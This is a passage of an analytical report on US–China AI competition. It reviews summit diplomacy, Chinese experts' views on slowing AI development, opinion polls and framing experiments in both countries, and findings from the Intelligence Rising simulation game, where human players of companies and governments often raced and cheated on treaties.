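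Zhou Mi, a researcher at a trade institute under China's commerce ministry, told Global Times that Americans expect every rival to treat them as they would treat a rival. He may be right about Bessent, whose fear of a Chinese lead resembles Amodei's hopes for an American one. But Zhou offered no evidence that China would use a lead differently. Ma's explanation of the slowdown relied on the same kind of reasoning, since he assumed that American companies must want what any leader under pressure would want.

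The disagreement is largely about who should move first. Amodei wants the United States to widen its lead and then negotiate. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that China would like Washington to remove "containment measures" such as export controls if it wants cooperation on AI, because dialogue requires trust. Amodei's sequence would leave China with less to bargain with, while Jiang's would give China better chips before it had promised anything. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told KPBS that Beijing's difficulty is knowing what cooperation would look like with a country that is restricting its access to computing power.

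Each side can therefore accurately describe the other's proposal as a manoeuvre. The law professor Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, thinks China will never accept a pacing agreement that keeps it permanently in second place. He proposes that Washington threaten to throttle trade until both countries slow down. The threat would give China a reason to agree, but it would also look to Beijing like another attempt at containment, and China could retaliate by restricting rare earth exports.

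### The Washington summit

Xi came to Washington for a summit that began around 24 September, less than two weeks after Amodei's essay. The two governments agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that the White House named the AI talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump disliked the word "artificial".

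Xi said AI had to remain under human control. Before the meeting, Trump said that he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and that this was China's position too. Afterwards he told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He claimed a lead of "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", well above most measured estimates.

By Amodei's reasoning, a lead of a year or more would have made slowing down safer, but Trump treated it as a reason to keep going and share nothing. This counts against the view that fear of falling behind was driving him, at least that week. He may simply have wanted to be ahead, or to protect an investment boom on which American growth depended, and he would have had either motive even with a large lead over China.

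The incident channel is useful even between enemies, as the hotline between Washington and Moscow was after 1963. If an AI system caused a blackout in one country, its government could use the channel to ask whether the other had ordered an attack. Both governments could want this without trusting each other's long-term aims. The channel's creation is therefore equally consistent with a real rivalry between cautious governments and with a misunderstanding that talks might clear up.

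Little seems to have followed. Kanchwala reports that the status of the planned dialogue and the incident channel was uncertain by early December. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng apparently did not meet to discuss the subject at the November summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. That month, Washington tightened its rules on rented computing power.

### Chinese experts on pacing

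In November Amodei published a second essay proposing a legal speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Chinese experts responded at a forum in Hong Kong in early December. Gao Wen, who heads the Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen and sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount" and that regulators should not hold back progress because of any single worry. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, said that evidence and market forces should set the pace, rather than powerful people with vested interests.

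Their objections were narrower than the headlines suggested. Gao accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals, and Amodei wants to slow down some of the same systems. Gong asked for mandatory incident reporting and compared AI to civil aviation, which has progressed under strict safety rules. He also wanted the two governments to agree on what counts as an AI accident. Panellists reportedly agreed that recursive self-improvement had already begun. The moderator, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, warned that companies might not know in advance when a model would cross the limits set for it.

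Gong's remark about vested interests resembles the suspicion in state media. Gao's main reason was growth, which supports the view that domestic goals shape Chinese policy. His position would make sense even if he trusted Amodei completely, because a country that is behind has less reason to accept a pause, and because China's leaders want AI to raise productivity.

Outsiders cannot easily tell what Chinese experts believe from what they say in public. Yaqiu Wang reports that censors have removed articles urging the government to allow foreign AI tools and asking whether China was becoming an "AI island". If Chinese scientists who agree with Amodei prefer to keep quiet, three critics quoted in Global Times are almost no evidence of how many scientists disagree with him. Americans can speak more freely but are not always more candid, since an executive who asks for chip controls and a president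 who refuses to slow down both have investors and voters listening.

Private writing is a little more revealing. ChinaTalk found that the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu broke off a thought about communism in his September blog post because he worried that it would not get past the censors. The "cruel arms race" he felt forced to join was among companies, not countries.

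## Surveys, experiments and simulations

Outsiders have to guess at the beliefs behind a government's reaction to news about its rival. Pollsters can ask people what they believe, and experimenters can give people different information and compare their answers. Such studies are common in the United States but scarce in China, and nearly all cover ordinary people, who do not set AI policy.

### Military AI in nine countries

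The best recent survey covering both countries is about military AI. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026), the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in January 2026, with 1,000 each from China, Taiwan, the United States, Britain, Finland, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. Respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers preregistered the study, recording their predictions and methods before collecting any data.

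| AI's role | Not directly lethal | Lethal |
|---|---|---|
| Supports decisions | Finds enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identifies targets for future air strikes |
| Works with a human in charge | Recommends safe evacuation routes during combat | Suggests attack options during combat |
| Acts alone | Controls drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detects and destroys enemy units without human intervention |

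The last use was the least popular in every country, but its average support fell below the midpoint of the scale only in Britain, at 3.89. Only about 5 per cent of the variation in support was between countries, so opinions differed much more within China and the United States than between them.

The strongest predictor of support for military AI was the belief that AI benefits society. With other attitudes held equal, each extra point on that scale was associated with 0.45 more points of support. Each extra point of hawkishness, or willingness to use military force, was associated with 0.17 more, and each extra point of trust in China, Russia and the United States to behave responsibly with 0.02 less.

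Trust in China had no clear link with support for military AI in any of the nine countries, including the United States and Taiwan. Distrust of Russia was linked to more support in Finland, Germany, Italy and Spain, so the method can detect such links. The China result counts against the belief explanation, which predicts that Americans who distrust Beijing will be keener on military AI. But distrust of China may make people more hawkish, and the model would then attribute some of the effect of distrust to hawkishness. Respondents also judged whether the military uses were appropriate, not how much to spend on them or whether to develop them before China does.

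People who thought AI was risky were slightly more supportive of military AI, which the researchers had not expected. One of their explanations is a security dilemma, in which people want their own army to have a dangerous technology because they expect other armies to get it. Another is that some people see AI as important in both good and bad ways. A survey taken at a single moment can't distinguish between these explanations.

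### Who Americans think is ahead

Many Americans believe that China leads in AI, although measurements put the United States ahead. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 36 per cent said China was more advanced in developing AI and 12 per cent said the United States was. Of the rest, 18 per cent thought the two were level and 33 per cent were unsure.

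The consultancy Public First got nearly the opposite result at about the same time. Futurism reports that 51 per cent of Americans in its poll thought their country was ahead, 24 per cent thought China was, and 25 per cent did not know. According to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, the company polled more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, and majorities in 11 put China first.

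These American figures add up to 100, so they leave no room for people who think the countries are level. That can explain only part of the difference, because China would still have led by 36 to 30 in Pew's survey if everyone who called the countries level had chosen the United States. The rest must come from the samples or the wording. Pew asked about developing AI, while Public First asked about capability and innovation.

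The belief that China is strong in AI also predates DeepSeek. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a 2019 report from a research centre on AI governance, describes a survey in which some Americans rated their own country's AI research and others rated China's. About 46 per cent of the first group rated American research above average or the best in the world, and 52 per cent of the second group rated Chinese research that highly.

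### Leading and slowing down

*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) describes a 2025 Gallup poll in which 85 per cent of Americans agreed that global competition for the most advanced AI had already begun, and 79 per cent thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Yet 80 per cent wanted the government to keep rules on safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 per cent preferred the greatest possible speed with fewer rules. Most respondents therefore want the United States to lead in AI without racing, as this report defines racing.

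Gallup ran the poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, the think tank whose president called the contest zero-sum. The think tank had little to gain from finding that Americans would accept slower progress, which makes the result more credible.

The share of Americans who say US leadership in AI is important depends on the answers a survey offers and the cutoff used to report them. In RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), 72 per cent rated American leadership at least 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 meant critical to the national interest, and 57 per cent rated it at least 8. RAND took the 72 per cent figure as a "resounding yes" to the idea that America must win. In a Pew survey that offered answers in words, 43 per cent called leadership extremely or very important, 34 per cent somewhat important, and 22 per cent not too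 important or not important at all.

RAND also asked how worried people would be if China became the world leader in AI, and again 72 per cent answered 6 or more. People who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND concludes that the worry comes from views of China in general. If so, reassuring news about Beijing's AI plans might not reduce it much.

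In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters to weigh stricter AI rules against possibly giving up the lead to China. Most still chose the rules, and more Republicans supported them than opposed them (Swartz, *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*). In another Change Research poll a year earlier, most voters wanted to keep the American lead and slow China's progress.

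Support for a pause is also high, but the questions make it easy to agree. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67 per cent of 1,509 adults favoured pausing work on AI that outperforms people at most tasks until stronger regulations were in place. The question mentioned that some experts had proposed this, but it did not mention a rival. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for such a pause, found just under two-thirds in favour of stopping until safety is proven.

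None of these polls asked whether the United States should slow down if China refused to. Change Research's poll came closest, but a voter could want strict rules on deepfakes or data and still want research to move as fast as possible.

### What Chinese respondents say

The best direct comparison of attitudes to safety comes from Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, who surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In their conjoint experiment, respondents chose between pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random. Across all seven countries, putting safety first raised a policy's chance of being chosen by 12 percentage points.

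Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety. Chinese respondents also leaned toward safety, but the preference was too small to rule out chance (p = 0.072). Chinese support for regulating AI in general was still among the highest. Chinese respondents preferred national to international rules, while Americans had no clear preference. The hypothetical policies didn't mention a rival's actions, so the results can't show whether either public's preferences would change if the other country sped up.

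Chinese views of American intentions are clearer. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025) reports a survey of 2,000 people, conducted in July and September 2025 by Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which also published the essays on military AI. In the survey, 79 per cent agreed that the United States was trying to contain China's development and rise, and 13 per cent agreed that it wanted healthy competition. Only 8 per cent named technological competition as the most important factor in US–China relations, while 52 per cent named trade and economic interests. On a five-point scale of threats to China, a technological blockade scored 3.28 and uncontrolled AGI or superintelligence scored 2.86. The state documents also express more concern about American restrictions than about runaway AI.

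Some of the answers suggest a less inward-looking China. In the same survey, 76 per cent agreed that China could set up military bases overseas when necessary, even at the cost of more lives and property. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Chinese Public Divided on Whether Beijing Should Seek Shared Leadership* found the public split between wanting to share world leadership and wanting China to dominate. But in the council's *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, 61 per cent wanted Beijing to combine friendly cooperation with limits on American power as needed. Public opinion is a poor guide to government plans in either country, and people in China may hesitate to criticise their government to a pollster.

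There is much less evidence on AI itself. The Jamestown Foundation, which surveyed students at Tsinghua and Peking University about AI risks, noted that public survey data on Chinese views of AI were rare. There seems to be no published Chinese poll on whether the country is in an AI race, or whether it should slow down if the United States does not.

### Changing the description of the rival

GovAI's report includes a framing experiment on a US–China arms race, in which randomly chosen groups read different descriptions of the same situation. Everyone read that leading analysts believed such a race was beginning. Some then read a short article in which a National Security Council official urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China. Others read one in which Elon Musk warned of catastrophic war, or one that cited the physicist Stephen Hawking and appealed to the good of all humanity.

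Only the Musk article clearly changed opinions. It reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27 per cent, according to GovAI. The article warned readers about the danger of racing but did not discuss China's intentions. In the theoretical models described earlier, this corresponds to a catastrophe doing more harm. The Hawking article gave much the same warning without the same result, so the effect may depend on the messenger or the exact wording.

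The official's article made little difference, perhaps because everyone had already read that a race was starting. No group read that China was being cautious, so the experiment couldn't test whether good news about a rival makes people more willing to hold back. Americans also saw little conflict between spending more on military AI and working hard to cooperate with China. They weakly agreed with both, and their answers to the two statements were almost uncorrelated.

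A 2024 poll by the conservative America's New Majority Project gives a rough idea of how much fear of China can increase support for rapid AI development. At first, 19 per cent of voters wanted policies that would let Americans develop AI as quickly as possible. After they considered the threat of China becoming the world leader, 33 per cent did, though half still preferred limits. The same people answered before and after the warning, so some probably guessed which answer the pollster wanted.

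Support for autonomous weapons can depend on how they are described. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier research, cites a 2015 American experiment in which 41 per cent supported them when they were described as offensive and no more effective than the alternatives. Support rose to 61 per cent when they were described as more effective and as protecting American soldiers. The researchers changed two things at once, so it is unclear which mattered more.

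### An experiment in both countries

There seems to be no published experiment that varies the description of the rival in both the United States and China and then measures support for AI spending or safety rules. A useful one would give each person one of four accounts of the other country:

- It is racing to build AGI first.
- It is mainly spreading AI through its economy and is cautious about AGI.
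- It intends to use powerful AI against the respondent's country.
- No account at all, for comparison.

Researchers would also need to tell respondents how far ahead or behind the rival is, and vary this separately from its intentions, because people who read that China is racing may assume it is catching up. They could then ask about spending, safety rules and a pause that the other country refuses to join. To test for projection, they could ask what the respondent's own country should do with a decisive lead, and what the rival would do with one. If the two answers matched closely even among people who had just read detailed evidence about the rival, projection would be a likely reason. The Chinese version would have to define its term for AGI, because respondents could otherwise interpret it loosely.

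The samples would have to be large. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in support from p₁ to p₂, at the usual 5 per cent significance level, each group needs about

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

people. For a rise from 50 to 55 per cent, that is about 1,560 in each group, or 6,240 in each country. Finding out whether an account moves Americans five points more than it moves Chinese respondents would take about twice as many. The nine-country survey had 1,000 people in each country.

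### Games about an AI race

In a simulation, people can react to each other as well as to a description. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 sessions of the game Intelligence Rising, played between September 2020 and July 2024. Four teams usually represented the American and Chinese governments and two technology companies, such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn, the teams chose policies and divided up their research effort before learning what the others had done, and they could keep their moves secret.

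Most sessions had 8 to 12 players. The players included students, staff of AI companies and think tanks, and people at conferences of the effective altruism movement, which takes AI risk very seriously. At least 39 of the 43 games had some players with expert knowledge of AI or its governance.

When players could not see each other's research, they spied and cheated. Teams often hacked their rivals while condemning hacking in public. In one example, the Microsoft team signed a treaty not to advance AI capabilities until safety research was complete, then kept advancing them in secret. Governments that left negotiation until the last turns usually failed to reach an agreement that satisfied both sides, and hasty deals often ended in cheating, followed by cyberattacks or war. Players got better outcomes when they recognised the danger early, built trust over years and signed treaties with strict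 verification.

In the game, the technology companies almost always raced, even when all research was public. This gives some support to the theoretical finding that rivals who know they are close may take fewer precautions, though the companies were also competing for talent and breakthroughs.

The rules may have produced much of this behaviour. Each team had its own conditions for victory, and research followed a fixed sequence of steps towards AI that would transform society. Gruetzemacher and colleagues say they designed the game so that companies would race ahead unless governments acted. A known last turn also makes betrayal less risky, since nobody can retaliate afterwards. The three facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' moves and wrote the paper, and they acknowledge that they steered the story in particular directions. They filled in their record form for only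 17 of the 43 games, so much of the evidence comes from memory.

The teams playing China are an even weaker guide to how China would act. Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States and none in China, and eight were entirely online. When a team playing China launched a war to stop an American company, it was probably acting out what players in Cambridge or London thought Beijing would do. If those players were projecting their own thinking onto Beijing, their mistake would look like evidence about China.

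A better design would run the game many times with random changes, for example having no winner, having no fixed ending, or having advisers to Chinese officials play China. If players still raced without a prize for coming first, there would be stronger evidence that their beliefs about the other teams caused the racing.

### From respondents and players to leaders

Decision-makers probably favour restraint less than surveys of the public suggest. In the seven-country experiment, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional or managerial jobs cared less about putting safety first than others did. Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024), in *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, found a similar difference between 400 American voters and 120 AI researchers. The voters thought AI's dangers were more likely and more serious, and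 more of them wanted to slow down or pause. But the team had emailed 8,000 researchers, so the 120 who took part may not be typical.

American policy has also moved away from public opinion. The 2025 Action Plan sought dominance and lighter regulation when most Americans would have accepted slower progress in return for safety rules. Voters can still set limits, and senators may have had this in mind when they rejected the moratorium on state AI laws. But a voter who tells a pollster that rules matter more than beating China will not be blamed if China gets ahead. A president or company head would be blamed, and the company head would also lose customers.

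Players in simulations take the role of a leader but risk nothing by starting a war, and they have a few hours to settle questions that governments would spend years on. Gruetzemacher and colleagues noticed that even American players struggled to switch between playing a Democratic and a Republican president, so players would probably find it hard to portray Xi Jinping convincingly.

Surveys of insiders would be much better evidence, but few exist. CSIS's *Surveying the Experts* questioned 79 former American officials and China specialists in December 2025, and none thought China saw the United States as a close partner. Former officials can speak more freely than serving ones, but they no longer see current intelligence or make decisions. A similar survey of Chinese officials would be harder to run and to trust, because few of them would risk contradicting the Party's line even in an anonymous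 questionnaire.
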